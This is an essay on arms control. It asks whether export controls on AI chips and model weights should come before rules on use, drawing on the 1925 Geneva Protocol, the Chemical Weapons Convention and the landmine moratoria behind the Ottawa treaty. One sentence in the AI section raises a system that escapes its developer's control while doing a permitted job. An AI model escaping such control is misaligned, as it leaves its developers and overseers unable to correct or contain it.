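# Restricting supply or use first: export controls on AI chips and model weights as a first step in arms control

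## What counts as restricting supply, and what as restricting use?

Governments can limit a technology they regard as dangerous in two broad ways. They can restrict its supply by limiting who may make, sell, transfer or receive it, whatever the recipient later does with it. Or they can restrict its use by limiting what anyone may do with it, whoever made or owns it. Export controls restrict supply. They are national laws that require a government licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad or provide them to foreigners. A ban on releasing poison gas in battle restricts use. Both kinds of rule have long been applied to weapons. The choice between them has come up again with artificial intelligence (AI) because the United States already restricts exports of the computer chips on which companies build AI systems. *International law and advanced AI* (Baker, 2024) suggests that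 these controls could become the basis of a wider export regime shared with US allies, and that rules on the flow of chips could help enforce an international agreement on AI itself.

In a hypothetical case, a state fears a new weapon and has enough diplomatic influence to get one rule accepted this year. It could ask the few countries that make the weapon to promise not to sell it, or ask every country to promise not to fire it. A ban on sales would keep the weapon from spreading to new countries, but the makers would keep what they have. A ban on use would apply to the makers too, but the weapons would remain in stock, so the ban would depend on countries keeping their promise in a war. The state would presumably like both rules eventually, so it also has to consider which one would make the other easier to get next year.

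### The life of a weapon

A weapon goes through research, production, stockpiling and sometimes transfer to others before anyone uses it. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre sort arms control by the stage at which a rule applies, as they did in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Rules at the earliest stage keep states from getting the underlying technology, and their example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Next come bans on developing, producing or stockpiling a weapon, which don't restrict the underlying technology. The bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, for example, do not stop anyone from learning how explosives work. Other treaties let states build a weapon but cap the number, as New START did for American and Russian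 nuclear arms. The last category is rules on use in war.

Their definition of arms control covers every stage from research and development through production and fielding to use, but it doesn't list transfer as a separate stage. This omission matters little for most weapons treaties, but it matters for export controls because they act on transfer. The scheme therefore needs a transfer stage between possession and use.

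Rules on research, production and transfer all restrict supply. A cap on stockpiles is closer to a supply restriction than a use restriction, because it limits how much a state may hold regardless of what the state plans to do with it. Use restrictions apply only at the last stage, and they vary in strength. States can forbid all use of a weapon or only some ways of using it. Early maritime law, for example, let submarines sink merchant ships but required them to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard first. The ban on blinding lasers forbids the use of lasers designed to cause permanent blindness but, as Lamberth and Scharre point out, doesn't limit a laser's power. A finished treaty can also cover several stages at once, as the landmine ban does with production, stockpiling and use. Whether to restrict supply or use first is therefore a question about the order of steps, and either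 order may lead to the same treaty.

### Banning production and banning transfer

Restricting supply can mean banning production or banning transfer. A ban on transfer keeps others from getting the thing from its maker, but unlike a ban on production, it lets the maker continue to produce, store and use it. The NPT contains both. As Baker summarises it, Article I bars the recognised nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone, and from helping or encouraging other states to make them. It does not require the five to give up any of their own. The states without nuclear weapons agree not to develop any.

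An export control is a transfer rule of the same one-sided sort. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the US Commerce Department's export controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as sending an item out of the United States in any manner, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. An American firm that ships a controlled machine to an American customer in the next town has not exported it, and the definition does not cover what the customer then does with the machine. The rules reach further abroad, where the licensing provision of the U.S. Code also covers re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country.

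American export law leaves home production alone and also gives some protection to the military's supply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), the Commerce Secretary must refuse a licence if the export would do significant harm to the US defence industrial base, for instance by making an item scarcer for the Department of Defense. Such a rule leaves the exporter's own armed forces as well supplied as before, and possibly better.

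An export control therefore need not be arms control. Congress wrote three purposes into the Export Control Act of 1949: to protect the domestic economy, to further foreign policy and to guard national security. The economic purpose survives in places. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 742*, in its version of April 2026, still mentions controls on goods in short supply, including western red cedar and horses for export by sea. Because the same legal system can restrict weapons, hold back a rival's industry or limit timber exports, a government subject to the controls has reason to wonder which of these the exporting country intends.

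### One state, a club or a treaty

A single state can adopt an export control on its own. It can also declare a moratorium, a reversible halt that usually runs for a fixed time, or restrict its own use of a weapon. Germany, for example, withdrew its sawback bayonet in the First World War after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill soldiers found carrying one. Acting alone is quick, but it is not yet arms control as Lamberth and Scharre define it, because they reserve the term for agreements between states, including tacit ones.

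When one country restricts supply on its own, buyers may still be able to buy from sellers in other countries, a problem US rules call foreign availability. If a buyer can get a comparable item in sufficient quantity from a non-US source, the control doesn't keep the item from the buyer, and an American firm loses the sale. The Congressional Research Service notes that an applicant who is refused an export license can sometimes overturn the refusal by proving foreign availability.

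Exporting states have dealt with this by forming supplier clubs, groups that apply the same export controls by informal agreement. The four main clubs are the Nuclear Suppliers Group (founded in 1975, with 48 members in 2021); the Australia Group (1985, 43 members), which covers chemical and biological items; the Missile Technology Control Regime (1987, 35 members), which covers missiles and drones; and the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996, 42 members), which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Members agree on lists and guidelines, and each carries them out through its own law. The missile club's guidelines, for example, set a "strong presumption of denial" for the most sensitive items, and the United States puts them into effect through its export regulations (Federal Register, 2021). The clubs have little power over their own members. Wassenaar replaced COCOM, the committee through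 which Western states coordinated their Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc, but did not keep COCOM's rule that one member could block another's sale.

A treaty binds its parties in international law. Recipients can join as well as sellers, so a treaty can include promises not to acquire or use something, which a club of exporters cannot make for its customers. The legal force may matter less than one would expect, since CNAS finds that legal status had little to no bearing on whether an agreement succeeded. States broke binding rules on gas in the First World War, for example, but have complied with the informal Australia Group. Baker thinks that a small group of states could almost certainly agree on binding AI rules more easily than the whole world could, but that such a group would lack legitimacy with the countries it left out, which might then be less willing to join later.

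### How a licence system works

Most export controls operate through licences, and the American system is typical. Each entry on its Commerce Control List has a code, a description and a reason for control, and an exporter checks that reason against a chart of countries to see whether the destination requires a licence. Most exports don't need one. The Congressional Research Service reports that exports requiring a licence came to $6.3 billion in 2019, or 0.4 per cent of the total. Under an end-use control, the government can also require a licence for an unlisted item because of what the recipient will do with it, such as building a missile.

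An exporter who needs a licence applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security. *Part 750* gives the bureau nine days to decide the case, return it, ask for more information or refer it to other departments, chiefly Defense, State and Energy. A department then has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and if it sends no recommendation, the rules treat it as having no objection. Disagreements go up through a series of committees and can reach the President. The whole process must finish within 90 days, not counting time officials spend checking on the buyer or waiting for the applicant to answer questions.

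The regulations also set defaults for deciding applications, and these can differ by destination for the same item. For one group of advanced items, including quantum computing equipment and some chip-making technology, the Bureau of Industry and Security applies a presumption of approval to one set of countries, mostly allies and close partners. It applies a presumption of denial to another set, which includes China, and reviews applications for the remaining countries case by case. A strong enough application can in principle overcome a presumption of denial. A "policy of denial", which the same rules apply to most missile-related exports to Russia, leaves much less room for approval.

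If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must tell the applicant why, so far as national security allows, and what changes, if any, would lead it to reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond and can appeal a final denial. An approval covers only the item, end use and parties named in the application, and BIS can revoke it without notice. The licence therefore combines a restriction on supply with a condition on use, which makes the two harder to separate. It still makes sense to class it as a supply restriction, because the government has most of its leverage before the goods leave. US officials do carry out checks after shipment, but by then the buyer holds the goods in another country's jurisdiction.

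As of 2021, a criminal violation of the export controls could bring a fine of up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison, or both. Civil fines could reach $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and an offender could also lose the right to export. Of the 32,993 applications for physical goods that BIS reviewed in 2019, it approved about 85 per cent, denied just over 1 per cent and returned most of the others without action. The low denial rate understates how much the controls restrict exports because, as the Congressional Research Service observes, exporters often know in advance which sales officials are likely to refuse, and so do not apply.

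### The same stages for AI

An AI system, like a shell or a mine, has a life cycle. It begins with AI chips, which are processors built to do enormous numbers of calculations in parallel. The amount of calculation a developer has available or uses is called compute. In training, the developer runs large amounts of data through a model on these chips and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers improve. The resulting file of learned numbers is called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model, and the file, unlike a warhead, can be copied by anyone with access to it. Running the model means giving it an input and computing an output, which also takes chips. Users don't need to own these chips, because remote access lets a customer in one country use chips or a model in another over a network. The last stage is the act, which is whatever a person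 or a machine does with the output, from translating a letter to choosing a target.

Baker identifies three points in this chain where binding international rules might apply. States could control particular uses, as the European Union's AI Act does by prohibiting social scoring. They could control development, for instance by requiring a developer to notify other states before training an advanced system, or to protect the weights against theft. Or they could control the three main inputs, which are compute, data and algorithms. He considers compute the most workable input to control, because chips are physical objects that officials can count, track and withhold, and because very few firms make them.

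One rule can restrict both supply and use. Suppose states agree that nobody may train a model above a certain size. This restricts the use of chips, because owners may keep their chips but may not train such a model on them. It also restricts the supply of models, because it bans the production of any above the limit. People arguing about whether AI needs supply controls or use controls can therefore misunderstand each other if one side is thinking of chips and the other of models.

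| The thing | A supply restriction limits | A use restriction limits |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | who may make, sell, export or buy them | what their owner may compute on them, such as very large training runs |
| Model weights | who may train a model, publish its weights, or send or receive them | what a holder of the weights may run the model for |
| Remote access to a model | who may offer it, and to which customers | what a customer may do with the model's output |

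Each of Baker's control points has a drawback. A list of forbidden uses covers deliberate misuse, but not a system that malfunctions or escapes its developer's control while doing a permitted job. Rules on development can address that danger, but they need a threshold because small models pose little risk, and states would have to keep revising the threshold as the technology changes. Chip controls act earliest, so they are the furthest from any particular harm. On Baker's account, they would probably also require limits on the spread of finished AI systems and chipmaking technology, because a country that obtains either has less need to import chips.

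## Why did the 1925 talks on poison gas drop an export ban for a ban on use?

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of poison gas and germs in war, but it began as a proposal to ban the export of gas. The protocol came out of a conference that the League of Nations held in Geneva from 4 May to 17 June 1925 to write a treaty on the arms trade. The delegates gave up on restricting supply about three weeks after they first saw the proposal, and three weeks later they signed the ban on use.

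### How gas reached an arms-trade conference

Both sides had used gas on a large scale in the First World War. The peace treaties forbade Germany to make or import it, while the victors kept their own programmes. Jean Pascal Zanders's book chapter *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* describes an earlier attempt at a general rule. In 1922 Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the United States signed a treaty in Washington whose Article V banned the use of gas in war. A subcommittee there had considered restricting supply, but concluded that nobody could limit the manufacture of gases with growing peacetime uses. It recommended protecting cities from gas and leaving armies free to use it on each other. The US delegation rejected this advice and won a complete ban on use, but the treaty never took effect because France refused to ratify it over its rules on submarines.

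Five great powers had already signed a text on the use of gas by 1925, but the talks began with exports, largely because of the League's remit. Its members had agreed to reduce armaments and supervise the arms trade, and many of them thought that an organisation meant to abolish war should not write rules for fighting one. This made it easier to get gas onto the agenda as a traded good than as a method of warfare.

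The proposal also came from the United States, which the other countries badly wanted to please. It had stayed out of the League, and its refusal to ratify a 1919 arms-trade treaty had kept that treaty from taking effect. India's delegates observed that other delegations would concede a great deal to get an American signature this time, in a report held in the Qatar Digital Library's *League of Nations, Conference for the Supervision of the International Trade* (1925).

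### Burton's proposal and the objections to it

Theodore Burton, the congressman who led the US delegation, told the conference on 5 May that he would propose measures on the traffic in gas, and he read out the text two days later. Under it, states would "agree absolutely to prohibit the export" of gases and similar liquids "intended or designed for use in connection with operations of war". Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) dates the text to 5 May, but *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025), a longer history that follows the League's records meeting by meeting, dates only the announcement to that day.

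Burton himself raised two difficulties with an export ban. Someone would have to distinguish gases for war from gases for industry, and the ban would let producing countries arm themselves while keeping gas from everyone else.

Other delegates stressed the second difficulty. Admiral de Souza e Silva of Brazil said that the arms-trade treaty would need a companion treaty on manufacture. Greece wanted to judge the whole agreement by whether it treated producers and non-producers equally. Colonel Tevfik Bey of Turkey argued that a country with a chemical industry would always have the advantage in a gas war, so if some states prepared for one in peacetime, others would have to import the means to do the same. He added that the victim of a gas attack should be free to use gas in return.

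Suppose one country makes gas and its neighbour cannot. While trade is open, the neighbour can buy gas, so the producer has to reckon with retaliation. An export ban leaves the producer's stock untouched, and the neighbour must go without or build its own factory. The ban might therefore have increased the number of producers, when the League wanted fewer. Several European governments of the time saw the spread of gas to smaller states as good for their own security, and sold those states chemicals and whole factories. According to Arms Control Law, these governments feared that one side would have a near-monopoly.

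States without a chemical industry had an interest in this argument, but some producing states accepted it too. In *Arms Traffic Convention*, a file of British telegrams, Colonel Lowe (1925) told the War Office that an export ban would not affect the eventual use of gas, and would put non-producing countries at a serious disadvantage and expose them to an unscrupulous enemy. He also expected it to interfere with legitimate commerce, which would have affected Britain because it had a large chemical industry.

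Chemicals for war proved just as hard to separate from chemicals for industry. For other weapons, the conference could list military arms separately from hunting guns. For gas, its military committee turned to chemists whom the League had already consulted. André Mayer of the Collège de France reported that most of the substances were common materials that firms made in bulk for peacetime needs. Professor Zanetti of Columbia University thought that chemical works could switch to war production almost overnight. Colonel Réquin of France concluded that states might ban the export of some kinds of gas-filled shell but could never forbid the sale of the chemicals. A buyer could presumably import the chemicals and fill the shells at home.

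The lawyers also could not agree on whether international law already prohibited the use of gas. They needed an answer because the draft treaty let governments license exports of a weapon only if international law did not prohibit its use. Zoltán Baranyai of Hungary argued that the Versailles treaty already bound all its parties not to use gas, while Titus Komarnicki of Poland saw the Washington treaty as a moral condemnation and an attempt to make law. On 20 May the legal committee returned four options without choosing among them. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, some delegates also feared that regulating the trade would make gas look as legitimate as conventional weapons.

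### From exports to use

When the military committee discussed the question on 26 May, General de Marinis of Italy argued that a ban on use mattered far more than a ban on trade. He thought no state could be expected to stop trading in gas until all had renounced gas warfare. The Americans had by then narrowed their text to gases "exclusively" meant for war, but this did not address the inequality. Hugh Gibson, their second delegate, then proposed a text that banned use as well as exports and imports. Much of it fell outside the committee's remit, and the committee instead recommended a special conference later. The Soviet Union had stayed away from Geneva and was not bound by any existing treaty on gas, and de Marinis hoped it might attend such a conference.

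By 27 May, the export ban had failed and the delegates had agreed only to hold more talks. The American government wanted more than that. Secretary of State Frank Kellogg cabled Burton a fallback, a resolution expressing the hope that states would try to stop exports of gas for war. He also suggested pointing to Article V of the Washington treaty and said he would ask President Coolidge about calling a conference. He was frank about wanting the United States to keep the initiative.

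On 5 June Colonel Lohner of Switzerland urged the conference to declare that international law already prohibited gas. Burton welcomed this and said that, since more than forty states had sent delegates, they could adopt the Washington wording at once and leave it open for others to sign. The Auckland Star's *Gas and Germs* (1925) reported that the offer came with a threat that Coolidge would invite the world to Washington to draw up a protocol unless the conference did so immediately. The delegates accepted Burton's proposal.

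The draft that Lord Onslow cabled to London on 7 June covered only gas (*Arms Traffic Convention*, 1925). General Sosnkowski of Poland, who had asked from the start for bacteriological weapons to be included, objected the next day. He said that germs were cheaper than gas and easier to make in secret, and that nobody could confine an epidemic to the battlefield. Burton had no instructions on the subject but agreed immediately. The delegates approved the final text on 10 June, and those with authority to sign did so a week later.

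The U.S. Department of State's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* credits France with the idea of a non-use protocol. Zanders, following League records, credits Burton, after a push from Lohner. On 5 June, the French delegate instead asked for guarantees of collective help against any country that started a war.

War chemicals were hard to tell from industrial ones, but that alone probably would not have defeated the export ban, since the delegates could have banned only the sale of filled shells. However, even an export ban that worked perfectly would have favoured the producers, while a ban on use applied to producers and non-producers alike. A ban on use was also easy to adopt, because the wording existed, the great powers had already signed it once, and no government had to close a factory or admit an inspector.

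### What the protocol left open

The protocol bans only the use of gas, so states could go on researching, producing, storing and selling it. They were bound only towards each other, so the text did not protect colonies, rebel movements or countries that had not joined. Many governments, including those of Britain, France and the Soviet Union, also declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy or its allies broke the rules. In practice this made the protocol a promise not to use gas first. It also gave governments a reason to keep stocks, because they could not retaliate with gas unless they had some. The protocol provided for no inspections and set up no body to investigate alleged attacks.

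The ban on use did not slow the spread of the weapons. Arms Control Law reports that the share of independent states with an active offensive chemical warfare programme was never higher than on the eve of the Second World War.

Italy ratified the protocol in 1928 but used gas in its war on Ethiopia, which joined the protocol in October 1935, just after the Italian invasion began. Ethiopia had no gas and no industry to make it, so it was the kind of country the non-producers had worried about in 1925. The ban on use failed to protect it, and an export ban would have failed too, because Italy had its own chemical industry.

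The U.S. Department of State judges that states generally observed the protocol in the Second World War. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China. The United States had not ratified it either. A Senate committee backed it in 1926, but strong lobbying kept it from a vote. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom's *Can We Outlaw Poison Gas?* (1927) tried to rally public support, but the United States ratified the protocol only in 1975. President Roosevelt nevertheless said in 1943 that civilised opinion had outlawed gas, and he promised that the United States would use it only if its enemies did so first. Because he both appealed to the norm and threatened retaliation, it is hard to say how much of the wartime restraint was due to the protocol. Italy and Japan both used gas against opponents who could not reply in kind, which suggests that fear of retaliation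 accounted for much of the restraint.

Iran and Iraq had both been parties to the protocol for about fifty years when they went to war in 1980. United Nations investigators found evidence of mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun in Iran in 1984, and in 1986 they named Iraq as the user. The protocol still gave the UN a legal basis for a standing procedure to investigate such attacks, which the UN set up in 1987. In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris to reaffirm the ban.

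### Export controls return

Iraq had bought much of what it needed through ordinary trade with foreign companies. Several governments responded by requiring licences to export certain precursors, the chemicals used to make the final agent. But their lists differed, so a buyer refused by one country could try another. In June 1985, Australia brought 15 governments together in Brussels to align their controls. That meeting grew into the Australia Group, a club of supplier countries that now keeps common lists of precursors, biological agents and equipment such as corrosion-resistant reactors.

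Burton had asked for an absolute ban in 1925, but the exporting countries were now licensing sales case by case, so most of the trade could continue. They also didn't need the buyers' consent, which a treaty would have required. And they could justify refusing a sale by pointing to the use of gas, which the protocol already prohibited. That gave them an answer to the lawyers' old question about why anyone should refuse to sell.

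Even so, developing countries revived the complaint about inequality, objecting that a club of mostly rich exporters was deciding which chemicals they could buy. In August 1992, as talks on a full ban were ending, the group's members promised to review their controls, aiming to remove them for countries that joined and complied with the ban. The members have nevertheless kept their common lists.

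### A weapon defined by its purpose

The full ban is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997. Its parties may never, under any circumstances, develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. This rules out retaliation, and most states have since withdrawn the reservations they had attached to the protocol. Parties must also destroy any chemical weapons they have, along with the plants that made them, and accept inspectors from a permanent organisation in The Hague. The convention treats producers and non-producers alike, as Greece had wanted in 1925.

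To do this, its drafters had to solve the problem that the chemists at Geneva could not. They used the general-purpose criterion. Any toxic chemical or precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against gas, and in types and quantities that fit that purpose.

The German army released chlorine at Ypres in 1915, and waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a town's waterworks may hold tonnes of it, because the purpose is permitted and the amount is plausible. If the town held fifty times what its plant could ever use, the quantity would no longer fit that purpose. If an army prepares a single cylinder of chlorine to drop on a village, the cylinder is already a chemical weapon. The convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what states must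 declare and what inspectors routinely visit. Chlorine is on none of them, but the convention's test of purpose and quantity still covers it, as it would a poison that nobody has invented yet. The convention's investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqib in 2018.

Burton's draft, too, contained a test of purpose, in the words "intended or designed". But under an export ban, officials would have had to judge at the border what a foreign buyer would later do with a common chemical. The convention makes the country where the chemical is held responsible for it, and inspectors can compare the stock with the needs of the plant that is supposed to use it. The test works because inspectors can measure how much of a chemical there is and check how it is used. It is much less clear whether AI has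 anything similar.

### What starting with use achieved and cost

The convention came sixty-eight years after the protocol. Arms Control Law says the negotiators learned that, without a global ban on use, states could not lawfully restrict anything else about a weapon. This claim is too strong as a general rule, because the Versailles treaty barred Germany from making or importing gas when no such ban was in force. But Germany had lost a war and had little choice. The claim is more convincing for states that negotiate as equals and can refuse.

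Banning use first gave governments a rule within six weeks, and later negotiators built on it in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The export ban might have produced nothing, because it would have been an article in the arms-trade treaty that the same conference adopted, and that treaty never entered into force.

Because the 1925 agreement banned only use, countries could lawfully build up gas for most of the century. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention eventually declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of these declared stocks in July 2023. Soldiers and civilians in Ethiopia, China and Iran died from gas that its owners had been free to make. However, the 1925 choice does not explain the whole delay in banning production. The Cold War powers argued for decades over inspections, which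 a production ban would have needed whichever rule had come first.

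## Did export moratoria lead to the ban on landmines?

Governments gave up on an export ban for poison gas and settled for a ban on use, but they restricted landmine exports before agreeing on a wider ban. In October 1992 the United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person touches or approaches them. Dozens of countries declared similar moratoria, and in 1997 governments agreed on a treaty that banned the mines' use, stockpiling, production and transfer. The moratoria may have opened the way to the treaty, but the order of events doesn't show that they did, because campaigners were pressing for a full ban throughout those years.

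### The rules of 1980

A protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) already prohibited the indiscriminate use of mines but let armies go on laying them. It did not cover civil wars, although insurgencies in poor countries accounted for most of the indiscriminate mining. It also had no procedure for dealing with violations. According to a 1993 bill in the U.S. Congress, the number of civilians killed and maimed by mines had multiplied since the protocol took effect in December 1983. The United States had signed the convention but not ratified it.

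### Why Washington began with exports

Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont wrote the American moratorium. According to the text on CustomsMobile, the law barred the US government for one year from selling or transferring anti-personnel mines abroad, licensing their export, or paying for them through foreign aid. Congress kept extending the period, eventually to 22 years, ending in October 2014.

The 1992 law halted only transfers of landmines, though some later accounts say it also banned their manufacture. In the law, Congress noted that more than 35 countries, including the United States, made landmines. It asked for international agreements to prohibit exports but only to "further limit" production, possession and use. In 1994 Leahy introduced a separate bill for a one-year halt to American production, and a House bill in the same Congress also proposed a production moratorium. Neither bill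 would have made much sense if production had already stopped. Wurst's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*, citing Human Rights Watch research, reports that the Pentagon received its last order of mines in November 1996.

Halting exports was an easy first step for the United States because it had little export trade left. In the ten years before the law, the State Department had approved ten commercial export licences, worth $980,000 in total. In the last five of those years, the Defense Department had approved the sale of 13,156 mines for about $840,000. Wurst puts exports between 1969 and 1992 at 4.4 million mines, so most of that trade had probably ended well before Congress acted. The halt also took no mines away from American troops, and the United States still held about 14 million in 1997.

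Even so, the law met "strong Pentagon opposition", Leahy told Porth, an editor of a US government journal, in August 1997. With so few sales at stake, the Pentagon was probably more worried about further restrictions. The law said that the United States should seek limits on use and production, and in 1996 Congress voted for a one-year halt to most American use of the mines, to begin in 1999. Leahy said the Pentagon had fought that measure very strenuously too.

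Congress could also act without waiting for anyone else, because legislators can tell the government to stop issuing export licences even though they cannot negotiate a treaty. Arms control usually starts with the president, and Leahy said he knew of no other case in which Congress had taken the lead. Congress wrote in the law that the United States should "set an example" by halting export licences. Leahy compared this with President Kennedy's decision to halt nuclear tests and challenge other countries to do the same. He thought a country that had already given something up was in a better position to ask others to follow.

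### How the moratoria spread

Other governments followed. The European Parliament called for a five-year moratorium within months of the American law. On 16 December 1993 the UN General Assembly urged all states to halt exports of anti-personnel mines "that pose grave dangers to civilian populations", and noted that several states had already declared moratoria (*General and complete disarmament*, 1994).

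The wording let governments decide which mines posed grave dangers, and some used this to restrict only certain exports. In July 1994 Britain stopped exporting mines that could not destroy or disarm themselves after a set time. British charities called this cynical, because Britain had not exported such mines since 1985. Humanitarian Practice Network's *Campaigns to Ban Anti-Personnel Mines* (1994) also reports that Switzerland and the Netherlands would still sell mines to countries that had ratified the 1980 protocol. Ten countries had halted exports of all anti-personnel mines by September 1994: the United States, France, Belgium, South Africa, Israel, Germany, Spain, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Argentina.

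The European Union adopted a common export moratorium on 12 May 1995. Belgium went further that year and passed the first national law against landmines. The law ran for only five years and did not prohibit stockpiling, so the army could have used its mines in an emergency, although people often describe the law as a full ban. In January 1997, Austria passed a permanent ban that covered stockpiles.

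American legislators were also moving from restricting exports to restricting use. A Senate bill in the 1995–96 U.S. Congress described moratoria on use as an "interim step" toward eliminating the mines. It would also have denied American arms to governments that exported mines. Leahy and his allies treated the export halt as the first in a series of restrictions, which is how a supply-first strategy is supposed to work. Other governments had not agreed to any such series, and a country could stop its exports and still regard mines as an ordinary defensive weapon.

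### From failed talks to a treaty

By then, governments were renegotiating the rules on use. In February 1993 France had asked for a review of the CCW, and the talks ended in Geneva on 3 May 1996 with an amended protocol. It extended the rules to civil wars and would eventually ban mines that lacked self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms, but it placed almost no new limits on mines that had them. The talks worked by consensus, so governments that opposed a total ban could block it.

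Canada responded by inviting governments that favoured a ban to Ottawa in October 1996. Fifty governments took full part. At the end of the meeting, Foreign Minister Lloyd Axworthy asked them to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, say this took the governments by surprise and success was far from certain. Many people thought the amended protocol was the strictest agreement possible.

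Austria circulated a draft within weeks, and governments discussed it in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels over the next six months. In Brussels, 97 states signed a declaration in June 1997 supporting a comprehensive ban. Only those states could vote at the final conference in Oslo in September, where a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. Countries that opposed a ban could therefore attend but not block it. The conference adopted the treaty on 18 September. In December, 121 governments signed it in Ottawa, and it took effect on 1 March 1999.

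The negotiators treated supply and use as parts of one rule. Maslen and Herby, who were both in the Red Cross delegation, call the ban on use the treaty's central purpose and say that no other prohibition could be absolute without it. An army that may lay mines in an emergency has a reason to stockpile them and keep a factory ready to replace them. One state asked to be allowed to use mines in exceptional circumstances, but the others refused because they thought this would undermine the whole treaty. Ecuador argued, conversely, that states would respect a ban on use only if production and export were banned too.

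The comprehensive ban also needed less inspection than a limit on the number of mines would have. One Western negotiator told Wurst that a few hundred hidden mines would not greatly change the humanitarian problem, and the treaty could therefore concentrate on widespread use. The Red Cross encouraged states not to let arguments about verification delay the ban. The final text requires annual reports and allows fact-finding missions, but it does not create a permanent inspectorate like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

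### Did the moratoria cause the ban?

By mid-1997, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, more than 50 countries had halted exports. About 30 had banned or suspended use, 20 had stopped production and 15 had begun or finished destroying their stocks. Governments evidently found it easiest to stop exporting. One can read these figures as a sign that many countries had begun to move step by step toward the treaty.

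The early moratoria fit this reading fairly well. Of the ten countries that had halted all exports by September 1994, eight later joined the treaty. The exceptions were the United States, which had started the trend, and Israel. But most of the eight were European democracies with active campaigns at home, and they might well have joined without a moratorium. Russia and Singapore announced moratoria only on exports of mines that did not self-destruct, and neither joined.

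The timing also makes it harder to credit export moratoria with the ban. The EU's common moratorium covered fifteen countries, and at least five others had halted exports by the time the Geneva talks ended in May 1996, but those talks failed to produce a ban. Wurst says only four countries supported language calling for a comprehensive one. Maslen and Herby say more than 40 states already favoured a total ban, so some governments may have supported it in principle without fighting for it at the conference. On either account, the export halts had not created enough agreement for a ban by consensus. Canada and Austria secured one by leaving that forum and negotiating with the states that were willing to join.

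Campaigners had wanted a full ban from the start. Six organisations from Europe and the United States began planning a joint campaign in 1991, and in October 1992, the month Leahy's moratorium began, they called for an end to the use, production, stockpiling and trade of landmines. Rutherford (2000), in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda*, argues that such groups put the ban on the international agenda and then changed how governments saw the weapon. They publicised its effects on civilians, argued that it had little military value and won over influential politicians. He contrasts this with most arms control treaties, which major powers started.

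Some former soldiers also doubted the military value of landmines. In 1996, fifteen retired senior American officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, wrote that the mines were not essential. A Red Cross study, endorsed by 55 former military personnel from 19 countries, called their value questionable. This argument mattered more for a ban on use than for an export halt, because a government can stop exporting landmines even if its own army considers them indispensable.

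Many campaigners thought that export moratoria would do little to reduce casualties. They argued, as the Humanitarian Practice Network reported in 1994, that if rich countries kept the mines for themselves, poorer ones would also consider them legitimate, and those that could not import them would make cheap ones at home. Non-producing countries had raised the same objection to an export ban on gas in 1925. Campaigners did see some value in the moratoria, because the measures marked landmines as an unacceptable kind of weapon.

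The effect of the moratoria is hard to separate from that of the campaign because the same people promoted both. Rutherford cites a January 1993 letter from Leahy to Handicap International, one of the campaign's six founding organisations, that encouraged France to call for a review of the 1980 rules. France did so the next month. Leahy was therefore already working to restrict use three months after his export halt began. If he and the campaigners caused both the moratoria and the treaty, the moratoria could have come first without contributing much to the treaty.

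Most of the people who wrote about these events also took part in them. Leahy had his law to defend, Maslen and Herby had worked on the treaty, and Rutherford had testified at one of Leahy's Senate hearings. Still, their accounts agree on enough to support a modest conclusion. The moratoria gave sympathetic governments an early step to take and campaigners a precedent to cite. They did not win over the reluctant governments, and the decisive steps in 1996 and 1997 came from the campaign, the Red Cross, and a few governments willing to act without consensus. The treaty might have come later without the moratoria, but I can find no good reason to think it depended on them.

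### The American alternative

The United States wanted a ban too, but on different terms. Two weeks after the Geneva talks, President Clinton renounced most use of mines that did not self-destruct, except in Korea, and promised to seek a worldwide ban. In January 1997 his administration took the issue to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating body in Geneva. *U.S. Seeks Global Land Mine Ban* (Kozaryn, 1997) reports that Clinton also pledged to make the export ban permanent and capped the American stockpile.

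Ralph Earle of the US arms control agency presented the administration's argument to the conference in July 1997. He said the only way to stop irresponsible use was to eliminate the source of the mines, which meant including the potential exporters. More than half of the conference's 61 members, among them Russia and China, had not supported the Brussels declaration. Earle thought many exporters would more readily accept an export ban they had negotiated themselves.

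Earle had a point about who was missing, but the Conference on Disarmament required consensus, and some members opposed any ban on mines while others wanted nuclear disarmament to come first. By late June it had only appointed an Australian ambassador to consult on whether to negotiate, and it could do that only because Syria's delegate left the room. Leahy, who supported the Canadian process, said that the conference could go on for years while armies laid millions more mines.

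Canada also tried to include the United States by suggesting a short general treaty with four separate protocols, on production, stockpiling, transfer and use. A government could then have accepted the ban on transfer, for example, and put off the ban on use. Each country would have chosen the order of its own steps, and many might have stopped after the first. The United States rejected the idea because it still expected to move the talks to Geneva.

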